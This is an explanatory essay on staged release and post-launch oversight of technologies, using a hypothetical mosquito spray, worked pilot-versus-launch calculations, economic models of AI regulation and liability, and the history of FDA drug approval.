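# Staged Release and Post-Launch Oversight of Powerful Technologies

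## What staged release and post-launch oversight are

Staged release means making a technology available in steps, to more people or with more capability each time, with a decision between steps. Post-launch oversight means watching the technology once people use it, with the power to correct it, withdraw it or make its maker pay for the damage. Medicines reach the public this way, and much software does too, though more loosely. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to publish AI models, describes the time between stages as time for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious users and studying possible harms.

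### One product, from first test to compensation

Suppose a company invents a garden spray that kills mosquitoes for a whole summer with one treatment. The company sells in a region where mosquitoes carry a disease that kills some people every year. It does not yet know how the spray affects bees, streams, or a child who plays on treated grass for five summers.

Staged release begins with closed testing. The company's own managers make the decisions, within any law that governs experiments on people, based on laboratory work and a few fenced plots with 300 volunteers living beside them. Almost everything is still reversible, since the company can destroy its stock and clean up the plots. But the company can learn only a limited amount from so few people. If the spray makes one person in 10,000 seriously ill, a test on 300 people has about a 3 per cent chance of including a case.

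The next stage is trusted access, in which only vetted users or organisations may use the product. The company sells to licensed pest-control firms, chosen by the company or a public authority, which record where they spray and report what they see. The evidence now comes from real gardens. With 20,000 people exposed, the chance of at least one case of the rare illness rises to about 86 per cent, though a doctor still has to connect it with the spray. If something goes wrong, the company can telephone every firm and stop all spraying by evening, but the residue already in the soil stays there. Hosted software, which runs on the provider's own machines, is easier to withdraw. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, recommends starting with a few selected deployers because the provider can then update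 or shut down every copy with little disruption.

At general availability, anyone may buy the spray on ordinary terms. If the law requires premarket approval, an authority must first judge the evidence from the earlier stages; otherwise the company's board decides alone. The ability to undo the release drops most sharply at this step, because bottles sit in a million garages, a recall notice reaches only some of the owners, and towns may have stopped draining their ponds. Digital products can pass this point by accident, and nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

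After launch, post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of evidence about a product in use, replaces testing. Poison centres, doctors and beekeepers send in reports, and the company or the authority decides what to look for in them. *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974), a record of U.S. Senate hearings on drug regulation, includes a statement by Alexander Schmidt, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Schmidt called the first year or two after marketing the most critical period in a drug's life, because use widens quickly and unforeseen reactions generally appear then. But his statement also describes a harm that took far longer to discover. Doctors in the 1940s and 1950s gave pregnant women the hormone drug DES to prevent miscarriage, but the researcher Arthur Herbst did not show until 1971 that their daughters had a markedly raised rate of vaginal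 cancer.

If the reports on the spray are bad enough, the company corrects the problem or withdraws the spray from sale, either by choice or because an authority orders it. Correction may mean printing a warning to keep the spray away from hives or changing the formula. To decide, the company and the authority need to know how people and bees fare in treated districts compared with untreated ones, and what householders would use instead. Withdrawal prevents new exposure but does not undo past exposure, and it lets the mosquitoes return.

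The last step is compensation, when a court, an insurer or a public fund decides, for example, whether a spray killed a particular beekeeper's bees. This is a narrower question than whether the spray kills bees. Money can replace hives fairly well, but it can't make up for a child's death. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, also affects the earliest decisions, because a company that expects to pay has a reason to test longer before release.

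### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

Each decision to proceed or wait can be wrong. Wrongful approval means releasing a product that does more harm than good, and wrongful delay means holding back one that would do more good than harm.

People harmed by a product's release are easier to identify than people harmed by its delay. If the spray poisons a child, doctors can confirm it with a blood test and reporters can interview the parents. If the company or the regulator waits two years too long, the spray would have saved some of the people who die of mosquito-borne disease in that time, but nobody can tell which ones. Their families have no reason to think about a product that was never on sale. These deaths can only be estimated, by comparing the actual death rate with the lower rate that would have occurred if the spray had been available.

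*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, bases an argument on this gap. The critics hold that wrongful approval tends to correct itself because it leads to complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews, whereas wrongful delay produces no particular event to complain about. Their best example comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The critics allow one exception, AIDS patients, who were organised and vocal enough to make delay embarrassing. The Covid-19 pandemic was another exception. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is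 Invisible No More* (2021) took a newspaper attack on the FDA's slowness over home tests as a sign that ordinary readers could now see the victims of delay.

A regulator need not lean towards delay, because visible victims are only one source of pressure on it. A manufacturer with an application pending is another. Townhall's column *What Do the Dems Do After They've Done Their Worst* (2014) quotes Schmidt as saying in 1974 that no congressional committee had ever investigated a failure to approve a drug. Yet in August of that year Senator Edward Kennedy opened the Senate hearings by setting out both complaints, that the FDA kept good drugs from Americans and that it let bad ones through. Eleven present and former FDA employees then testified, and in Kennedy's summary they said that superiors questioned their judgement only when they turned a drug down. Richard Crout, who ran the agency's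 Bureau of Drugs, denied this and said that no one there wanted "another thalidomide", meaning the sedative that had caused severe birth defects.

There is also no single correct balance between the errors. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how high a chance of passing an ineffective drug a trial should tolerate, given how deadly the disease is. The conventional figure is 2.5 per cent. The paper's figure is 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer, treated as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, and 1.2 per cent for prostate cancer, so the conventional standard is much too strict for the first and somewhat too lax for the second. The FDA has moved a little in this direction. Its January 2026 draft guidance, quoted in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science's *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026),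 mentions weighing the consequences of both errors when a company and the agency design a trial.

### Control before launch, control after it, and who sets the stages

Control before launch requires permission before a product reaches the public, such as an approval, a licence or a censor's certificate. Control after launch allows the product out and responds to its effects through surveillance, recalls, fines and damages. An authority that decides before launch has to predict harm from limited evidence, and its typical mistake is delaying a product it should have allowed. An authority that decides afterwards has better evidence, but some of that evidence comes from injuries to people. Most systems combine the two approaches. Staged release does too, because each stage releases the product to some people while testing it before it reaches everyone else.

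The stages of a release can be set by the maker or by law. No law required OpenAI to release GPT-2 in stages. A maker that stages a release voluntarily can shorten a stage when money runs low, and its competitors don't have to do the same. If the law requires the stages, the maker cannot skip one, but it also needs an official's agreement to move faster when the evidence is good. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes this distinction for AI. Earlier proposals for "structured access", in which users reach a model only through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access, left the decisions to the developer. *MAIAM* would have regulators run the tiers instead. The 2026 restrictions on AI models have made the question of who should run them a practical one.

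### Why the maker's launch date may be the wrong one

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither maker nor buyer, such as a beekeeper next door to a treated garden. Suppose that launching the spray this spring, without a further year of tests, would bring the company an extra $10 million in profit and its customers $3 million in value beyond what they pay. It would also cause $15 million in expected damage to beekeepers and towns downstream, which the tests would have prevented. The company launches because it gains $10 million, but society loses $2 million. If the spray also reduces bites for neighbours who didn't buy it, and this is worth $6 million to them, society gains $4 million and the early launch is right. The company considers neither externality, so its launch date may be too early or too late, depending on which is larger.

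Harm to the buyers themselves is different, because people pay less for a product they think may hurt them, which gives the maker a reason to make it safer. This incentive fails when buyers are misinformed or cannot control their own use. Economists call the resulting harms "internalities".

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this for a developer who can first "beta test" a product by releasing it to a small group to learn about its social costs. When uncertainty about harm to outsiders is low, the developer and society both want immediate release; when it is very high, both want a test. In between, the developer releases to everyone, though society would be better off testing. They disagree again once the results are in, when the developer keeps selling some products that society would withdraw. This happens because the developer counts only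 its own share of the external harm, while society counts everyone's. The outsiders may be competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of rival AI developers, a firm that fully counts its own expected ruin still deploys too early, because its rival would be ruined as well. Both models assume that the externality is a harm and leave out benefits to outsiders, such as those to the neighbours who get bitten less.

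### The general cases for and against caution

Starting with a small release limits the harm from early mistakes. A fault that appears among 20,000 people injures far fewer than the same fault among 20 million, and hospitals can stock an antidote in the meantime. With software, a company can give defenders an early copy so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers look for them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that this gives defenders a real head start only if they finish their repairs before the public release and before attackers obtain something equivalent elsewhere. Some harm is also permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption mainly because parts of an economy that have adopted a technology, such as secondary schools using language models, may be unable to give it up when it proves harmful.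 Economists call the benefit of waiting and keeping that choice open "option value".

But each month of waiting loses whatever good the product would have done. Long procedures also favour established firms, which can pay for them and already have something to sell. In a 2024 model by Callander and Li, summarised by Guerreiro and colleagues, a regulator's interests are closer to those of incumbents than to those of newcomers, although the newcomers push for approval regardless of the harm to others. Small trials miss harms that are rare, slow, or appear only when many people use a product. No test on 500 people will show what a social network does to an election. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky preferred trial and error to "trial without error", and Truth on the Market's *Making Sure New Medicines Are Safe, Effective, and Approved Quickly* (2023) applies his argument to drug approval.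 Finally, rivals do not wait for a staged release to finish. Commey mainly argues that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one another way, and that if well-funded attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction leaves the defenders behind. Casual misuse and irreversible losses can still outweigh the defenders' gain, so Commey does not conclude that release is better.

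### Why medicines, media and platforms

Judging how large each effect is requires cases in which societies have tried different amounts of control, because arguments of this kind do not settle the question. Medicines require approval before sale. In the United States this dates from 1938, when Congress responded to the poisoning of scores of people by Elixir Sulfanilamide, a remedy sold without safety testing. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *deja vu fda* recounts that the new law authorised the FDA to review a drug's safety before sale. Amendments in 1962 also required proof that the drug works. For broadcasting and film, governments licensed stations and censors viewed films before audiences did. The authorities mostly feared harm to opinion and morals, which is harder to count than poisonings. Digital platforms faced almost no control before launch, so their founders opened them to the public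 when they liked, and legislators added duties later.

The three differ in more than how much they were controlled. A pill mainly affects the person who takes it, while a broadcast or a social network affects many people at once, partly through their influence on one another. Whether a regulator reviewed them before release therefore cannot alone explain why some did more harm than others.

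## When waiting is worth its cost

A company with a finished product can release it to everyone now, test it on a few people first, or keep it off the market. Testing first gives up most of the product's benefit during the test but provides information. That information is valuable only if it could change the company's decision, and its value depends largely on how much damage withdrawing the product can still prevent.

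### A pilot or a full launch: a worked example

Suppose a product in general use is worth $10 million a year for ten years if it is safe, and costs society $40 million a year if it is harmful. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful. The company can launch to everyone, or run a one-year pilot on 5 per cent of users. Either way, a year of use reveals whether the product is safe. Benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users, and a benefit in year ten counts as much as one today.

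Take first a harm that stops when the company withdraws the product.

- **Full launch.** A safe product earns 10 × 10 = 100. A harmful one costs 40 in the first year, and then the company withdraws it. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 90 − 4 = **86**.
- **Pilot.** A safe product earns 5 per cent of 10, or 0.5, in the pilot year and 9 × 10 = 90 afterwards, which makes 90.5. A harmful one costs 5 per cent of 40, or 2. The expected value is 0.9 × 90.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 81.45 − 0.2 = **81.25**.

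The full launch comes out ahead by 4.75, even though the harm is four times the benefit. The company would learn the same thing in the same year either way, so the pilot's only advantage is that it protects the other 95 per cent of users during that year. Withholding the product from them prevents 38 in harm if it is harmful and gives up 9.5 in benefit if it is safe, and it is nine times as likely to be safe. The pilot becomes the better choice only when the chance of harm exceeds 20 per cent.

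Now suppose that the harm continues for the whole ten years in everyone who was exposed, whatever the company does.

- **Full launch.** A harmful product now costs 10 × 40 = 400. The expected value is 90 − 0.1 × 400 = **50**.
- **Pilot.** A harmful product costs 5 per cent of 400, or 20. The expected value is 81.45 − 0.1 × 20 = **79.45**.

The pilot comes out ahead by almost 30, and it would do so at any chance of harm above about 2.4 per cent. The chance of harm and its yearly cost are the same as before.

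Finally, suppose the pilot misses a lasting harm half the time. When it finds the harm, the loss is 20, as before. When it misses, the company launches to everyone in the second year. The pilot users then suffer ten years of harm, a loss of 20, and the other 95 per cent suffer nine years, a loss of 0.95 × 40 × 9 = 342. The total is 362, and the average of 20 and 362 is 191, so the expected value of the pilot falls to 81.45 − 0.1 × 191 = **62.35**.

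| | Full launch | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm stops on withdrawal | 86 | 81.25 |
| Harm lasts ten years | 50 | 79.45 |
| Harm lasts ten years, pilot misses it half the time | 50 | 62.35 |

Even a mediocre pilot is therefore worth running when the harm lasts, because it beats the full launch unless it misses the harm more than about 86 per cent of the time. A pilot that always misses the harm is worth 45.25, less than launching at once, because the company has delayed the launch and learned nothing.

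Withholding the product for good is worth zero, which is less than every figure in the table. If the harm is lasting, a full launch becomes worse than withholding the product once the chance of harm passes 20 per cent, but an accurate pilot remains better up to about 82 per cent. A moderate risk is therefore not enough to justify never releasing a product. Withholding it might be justified if the pilot cannot stay small. If the first users can copy the product or pass it on, a release to 5 per cent may turn into a release to everyone, and the figure of 20 for a contained mistake no longer applies.

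### Option value and irreversibility

Economists first worked through the problem of lasting harm for forests and wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an area that could be permanently developed now or preserved for the time being, when nobody yet knows how much later generations will value it. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation uses the average of the possible future values and compares totals. Arrow and Fisher showed that this omits the value of being able to decide later, after learning more about what the land is worth. Because only preservation keeps that choice open, it deserves extra credit in the calculation, and an efficient policy will generally restrict development somewhat.

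Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value choose the irreversible option more often than they should. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect", and it holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Similarly, a gambler who cared only about average winnings would pay to see another card before making a bet that could not be taken back.

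In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the extra credit "quasi-option value", meaning the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the worked example with a lasting harm, a pilot year is worth 45.25 if the company learns nothing and 79.45 if it has a reliable answer at the end. The quasi-option value is the difference, 34.2.

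*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by waiting, from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments, which is the net gain from being able to postpone. In the example, the information is worth 34.2 and the delay loses 4.75, so the net gain is 29.45 (79.45 − 50). Even when quasi-option value is large, acting today is better if the delay would lose more than the information is worth.

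Irreversibility can also count against caution. The OECD points out that spending can be as irreversible as damage, and gives the example of fishing fleets, which have few other uses once built. If a regulator makes an industry build costly testing facilities, that money can't be recovered, whether or not the danger proves real. And if people die because an extra year of tests delays the mosquito spray, those deaths are irreversible too. Anyone who uses irreversibility to argue for delay therefore has to compare the permanent losses on both sides.

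*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the mathematical result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Such people may take the immediate benefit even though waiting would leave more choices open.

### The precautionary principle

All these calculations require the probability and size of the harm. Regulators often know neither, and the precautionary principle is the best-known rule for such cases. The weak form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations environment conference of 1992, contains a version of this that calls for cost-effective measures. Few people object to the weak form, but it doesn't tell a regulator how much precaution to take. The strong form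 prohibits an activity that might cause serious harm until its promoters have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that the strong form forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. The mosquito spray might poison children, so the company may not sell it. But withholding it might let people die of a disease it would have prevented, so the company may not withhold it either. People who apply the strong form and still reach a decision do so by overlooking one of the risks. Sunstein thinks ordinary psychology explains which one, since people notice a new danger that is easy to picture and overlook the harm that the status quo keeps causing.

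Defenders of the principle reply by narrowing it. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply a strict rule only where nobody has reliable probabilities, some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about the gains they give up by avoiding those outcomes. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds that nobody may use a version of the principle to justify a precaution that the same version would condemn. Sunstein also accepts a principle limited to catastrophes.

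The narrower principle avoids the contradiction, but it is much less useful for the spray, where lives are at stake whichever way the company decides and the lost benefit is far from trivial. There the regulator must still estimate probabilities, however roughly. A pilot can make the estimate matter less. In the example with lasting harm, the pilot is the best choice at any chance of harm from about 2.4 to 82 per cent, so two officials who disagree widely about the danger could still agree to run it.

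### How much evidence is enough

The pilot in the example has a fixed length and gives a clear answer at the end. But most evidence arrives in pieces, both before and after launch, and someone has to decide when to stop collecting it. *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models this decision. Nobody knows whether a product is good or bad for society. Noisy, public evidence arrives continuously, and everyone uses it to revise the probability that the product is good. Before launch, the firm has to pay for tests to get this evidence. After launch the evidence is free, but harm accumulates if the product is bad.

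A planner who controlled everything would need three thresholds. Before launch, the planner tests until the probability that the product is good rises to an adoption threshold or falls to a rejection threshold. After launch, the planner keeps the product on sale unless the probability falls to a withdrawal threshold, which lies between the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds are 20 per cent for rejection, 40 for withdrawal and 80 for adoption. The planner should keep testing an unlaunched product at 30 per cent, because more tests cost only their budget. But the planner should withdraw a product that has fallen to 30 per cent after launch, because its users bear the risk while the planner learns more. A product launched at 80 per cent may stay on sale at 60, although the planner should not launch it at 60. Withdrawal is final in the model and ends the learning, so the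 planner doesn't order it at the first bad report.

The firm earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch the product immediately and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways of changing this.

Under *liability*, the firm pays for every period in which a bad product is on the market. If the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for the whole harm of a bad one leads it to test, launch and withdraw exactly as the planner would. But many good products also help people who never pay for them. The firm then collects only part of the benefit but pays for all of the harm, so it gives up on testing too early, launches too late and withdraws too early. The best payment in this case is less than the harm, but even then the firm abandons some products that it should have tested further and launches others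 on too little evidence.

With *withdrawal regulation*, an authority orders a product off the market once the evidence against it reaches a fixed threshold. An authority could set liability at a level that leads to withdrawal at the same moment, but under a withdrawal rule the firm keeps everything it earned from a bad product before the order. This makes launching more attractive than it would be under liability, so the firm tests longer before giving up on a product. When testing is cheap, it also launches on weaker evidence.

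Under *authorisation*, the authority sets the standards for approval and withdrawal, but the firm decides how long to keep paying for tests. It may stop too soon if most of the benefit would go to others. It may also continue too long, because approval is profitable even for a bad product. A firm with discouraging results then has a reason to buy more tests and hope for a lucky run.

Liability produces more welfare than authorisation when a product's outside benefit, which the firm cannot charge for, is small, and less when it is large. Henry and colleagues compare withdrawal regulation with liability only on how firms behave, not on welfare. If an authority can combine all the instruments, it should set approval and withdrawal at the planner's thresholds for products with small outside benefits, and use liability to discourage excessive testing. For products with large outside benefits,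 it should drop liability, and approve more readily and withdraw less readily than the planner would, so that firms keep developing them.

Henry and colleagues see this leniency in practice. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers certify much of their own work, and a 2015 audit found that one manufacturer approved about 90 per cent of the design decisions on its aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification. This leniency fits the model, but it would also fit regulatory capture, which the model excludes by assuming that the regulator pursues only social welfare. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that capture is easy, so the observed leniency is weak evidence that leniency is optimal. Another strong assumption is that the firm's income is steady. Passengers and airlines may avoid an aircraft after a crash, which would discipline the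 manufacturer without regulatory action.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

The most instructive model for AI has changed its recommendation between versions. In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs about the risk. The developer chooses how far an algorithm departs from existing ones. A more novel algorithm is more useful, and its effects on outsiders are harder to predict. Once a test has shown those effects, society should release the algorithm only if

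harm per household ≤ *u* / (*N* + 1),

where *u* measures the algorithm's usefulness and *N* is the number of households. The developer's own limit is *u*, so with a million households it tolerates about a million times as much harm as society would.

Requiring approval only partly solves this problem. The regulator can block a harmful algorithm, but the developer still builds algorithms that are too novel, because it gives too little weight to the harm from those that are approved. Making the developer pay for all the harm solves it fully, since the developer's interests then match society's.

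Suppose, though, that the developer never has to pay more than its revenue. This cap makes no difference after a test, because if the harm to others exceeds the revenue, the payment takes all of the revenue and the developer withdraws the algorithm, as society would wish. Before a test, however, the developer can ignore the part of a disaster that it would never pay for, so it launches untested algorithms too readily and makes them too novel. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommended mandatory testing together with liability. But some algorithms don't need a test. Sergio Rebelo, one of the three economists, said in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024) that testing trivial changes would be like running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour.

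In the May 2026 version, Guerreiro and colleagues drop the assumption of shared beliefs. Developers are now more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot observe how optimistic they are. This undermines liability even when no cap applies. In the worked example with lasting harm, suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, the company puts it at 1 per cent, and the company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. By the company's estimate, a full launch is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 400 = 95, and a pilot is worth 0.99 × 90.5 − 0.01 × 20 = 89.4. It therefore launches fully at once, in good faith, although by the regulator's estimate this is worth almost 30 less than a pilot.

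The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But to get the size of the test right as well, the tax has to correct for the developer's beliefs, and more optimistic developers have to pay more. Every developer would then claim to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the number of users directly, in two stages:

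1. If the expected harm to everyone is smaller than the benefit, the regulator permits immediate release. Otherwise it allows only a "sandbox", a test on a limited number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator either permits general release or orders withdrawal.

In the model, the regulator only has to limit how many people a developer can sell to. It doesn't need to know what developers believe, because an optimistic developer always wants to sell to as many people as the limit allows. A larger test is more likely to produce information, but it also exposes more people. The right limit therefore rises with the ratio of society's expected gain from better decisions later to its expected loss from each additional test user now. In the 2023 version of the model, any test, however small, revealed the whole truth, whereas in the 2026 version a test can reveal nothing, and some uncertainty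 remains even when it succeeds.

The result also depends on a change that has received less emphasis. In the 2026 model, the developer has already designed its algorithm and no longer chooses how novel to make it. In the September 2024 version, Guerreiro and colleagues included both disagreement and a choice of novelty, and concluded that testing plus approval "doesn't guarantee efficient use of resources", because developers might still build the wrong things. By March 2025, they had removed the choice of novelty, and the two-stage policy achieved the social optimum. So liability was dropped from the recommendation partly because optimists discount it, and partly because the model no longer includes one of the problems that liability had helped to solve. A government that worries about what companies decide to build, as well as what they release, can't conclude from the 2026 result that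 a sandbox and an approval are enough.

The 2026 model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developers are right, the two-stage policy is efficient by that measure but causes wrongful delay. Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree little.

The model's treatment of irreversible release is less convincing. It represents irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so there is no later decision for a test to inform, and the best policy is to permit algorithms with a positive expected value and forbid the rest. But a release can be irreversible for the people it reaches and still leave the decision about everyone else open, as in the worked example, where a pilot was worth 29.45 more than a full launch. The model leaves out this case, where staged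 release has the most to offer.

### Whether learning requires adoption

Two other models differ on how fast society should adopt a new technology. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity in many sectors and might cause a disaster. Their argument about irreversible adoption supports a slow start, and the best path in their model accelerates as time passes without bad news. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), argues that the prospect of learning about harms can justify faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

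Acemoglu and Lensman differ from Gans on how society learns about a technology's harms. As Guerreiro and colleagues explain, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that uncertainty about a possible disaster resolves over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology, so waiting brings knowledge without exposing anyone to harm. Gans assumes that people learn about the harms by using the technology, in which case a society that waits learns nothing about them.

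In the worked example, the value of waiting depends on whether the harm can be discovered without anyone using the product. Suppose the harm is lasting, as before, and laboratories will establish the truth within a year even if nobody uses the product. Releasing nothing for that year is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, which beats both the pilot at 79.45 and the full launch at 50, because no one gets hurt while the laboratories work. If only use reveals the harm, holding the product back for a year and then launching to everyone is worth 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 360 = 45, which is worse than launching to everyone on the first day. The pilot is then the best choice again, because it reveals the harm with the smallest expected loss.

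Few technologies fit either assumption completely. Toxicologists can learn a good deal about the spray from animals and soil samples, but not whether householders will use three times the recommended dose. A single country can often wait and learn from its neighbours' experience, so it gets the information whatever it does itself. All countries can't do this at once, because somebody has to go first. A pilot on 5 per cent may also nearly always miss a harm that appears only in mass use, and if the miss rate is above 86 per cent, the pilot in the example is worth less than an immediate launch. A larger trial would then have to expose more people to a lasting harm in order to find it, and if regulators wait until the harm is plain, the product may by then be hard to control.

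## Approval before sale: the record of medicines

Medicines have the longest record of legally required staged release. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have tried to measure whether requiring staged tests and approval before a drug is sold helps patients more than it harms them.

### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, mainly to find out which doses are poisonous. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which the agency can stop or change at any time. The trials normally run in three phases.

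| Phase | Usual size | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people tolerate, how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and its common immediate side effects |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to act on the disease, and at what dose |
| 3 | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether patients do better with the drug than without it, and its less common side effects |

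Phase 3 trials usually settle whether a drug works. Patients recover or get worse for many reasons unrelated to their treatment, so researchers assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison group, which gets a placebo or the existing treatment. Where possible, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the drug is the likely cause.

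Even 3,000 patients are too few to detect rare harms reliably. If a drug injures one in 10,000 people who take it, the chance that the group includes even one case is only about 26 per cent. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug later.

After phase 3, the company applies for approval. The FDA's doctors and statisticians review the data, sometimes consult outside experts, and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. The label sets out that use, the dose and the known dangers, and the company may not promote the drug for anything else. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, put the cost of the process at over $1.1 billion and said the FDA's review took more than a year on average, after more than a decade of research and development.

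### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. The company did not have to show that the drug worked. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on companies that patented minor variants of old drugs and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. A former medical director of a drug company told the senators that drug companies, unlike those in other industries, "market so many of their failures".

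The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) doubted in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that Congress would have acted on these complaints alone. Thalidomide changed the politics. European doctors had given the sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of their children were born with missing or shortened limbs. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law because its reviewer Frances Kelsey was not satisfied with the safety data. But the company that hoped to sell it had already given it to American doctors for experimental use, with very little supervision.

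The 1962 amendments dealt with both complaints. They gave the FDA control over human testing, closing the gap that thalidomide had exposed. They also removed the 180-day limit and required companies to prove that their drugs worked as claimed. That requirement came from Kefauver's hearings and would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

### The fall in new drugs

Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Between 1963 and 1970 the average was 16.1. Peltzman estimated how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments by fitting a model to the years 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. It predicted about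 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs. The United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors before 1962, the doctors would have learned from experience and sales of the older drugs would have dropped after a few years, but sales barely dropped. He estimated that buyers of a year's new drugs before 1962 had wasted about $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them, while the drugs gave them about $43 million in value beyond what they paid. Counting the drugs that never appeared, he put the law's net cost to consumers at $330 million to $400 million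 a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. He cautioned that these figures were only orders of magnitude, and he left the law's effect on safety for a separate study.

The number of new drugs undoubtedly fell, but the model uses only 15 yearly observations, and its estimate of the law's effect includes the effects of everything else that changed around 1962. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful even if Congress had done nothing. Britain is an imperfect comparison too, because it set up its own committee on drug safety in 1963.

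The estimate of waste has a deeper problem because it assumes that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Doctors can see when a painkiller fails, but they cannot tell from a few dozen patients whether a heart drug lowers the risk of death from 6 per cent to 5, which is why controlled trials exist. Steady sales may therefore mean that doctors still had not noticed that a drug didn't work. Peltzman also checked his results against the American Medical Association's drug evaluations. On his deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful effect or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The proportion of poor drugs may therefore have halved, although he calculated that the money saved was still much less than the value of the drugs lost.

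By the mid-1970s, critics were complaining that the United States had a "drug lag", getting fewer new medicines than it should and getting them later than other countries. Developing a drug by then cost an estimated $24 million, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade.

### Faster review and its price

Congress responded to the complaints about slowness with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies would pay the FDA fees to review their applications, and in return the FDA would hire more reviewers and aim to decide by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, most recently until September 2027. The FDA usually aims to decide within ten months for an ordinary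 drug and six for one that promises a significant improvement in treatment.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales to estimate the value of the faster reviews at $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated the harm from drugs that companies had submitted under the first two user-fee acts and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even assuming that the acts were to blame for every one of these drugs and that none of the drugs had helped anybody, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 life-years.

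These life-years come from dividing the gain in dollars by $100,000, not from counting patients, and $7 billion to $11 billion of that gain is company profit. At $300,000 per life-year, the higher value that Philipson and colleagues consider, the same gain equals only 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower end of that range is less than the maximum loss.

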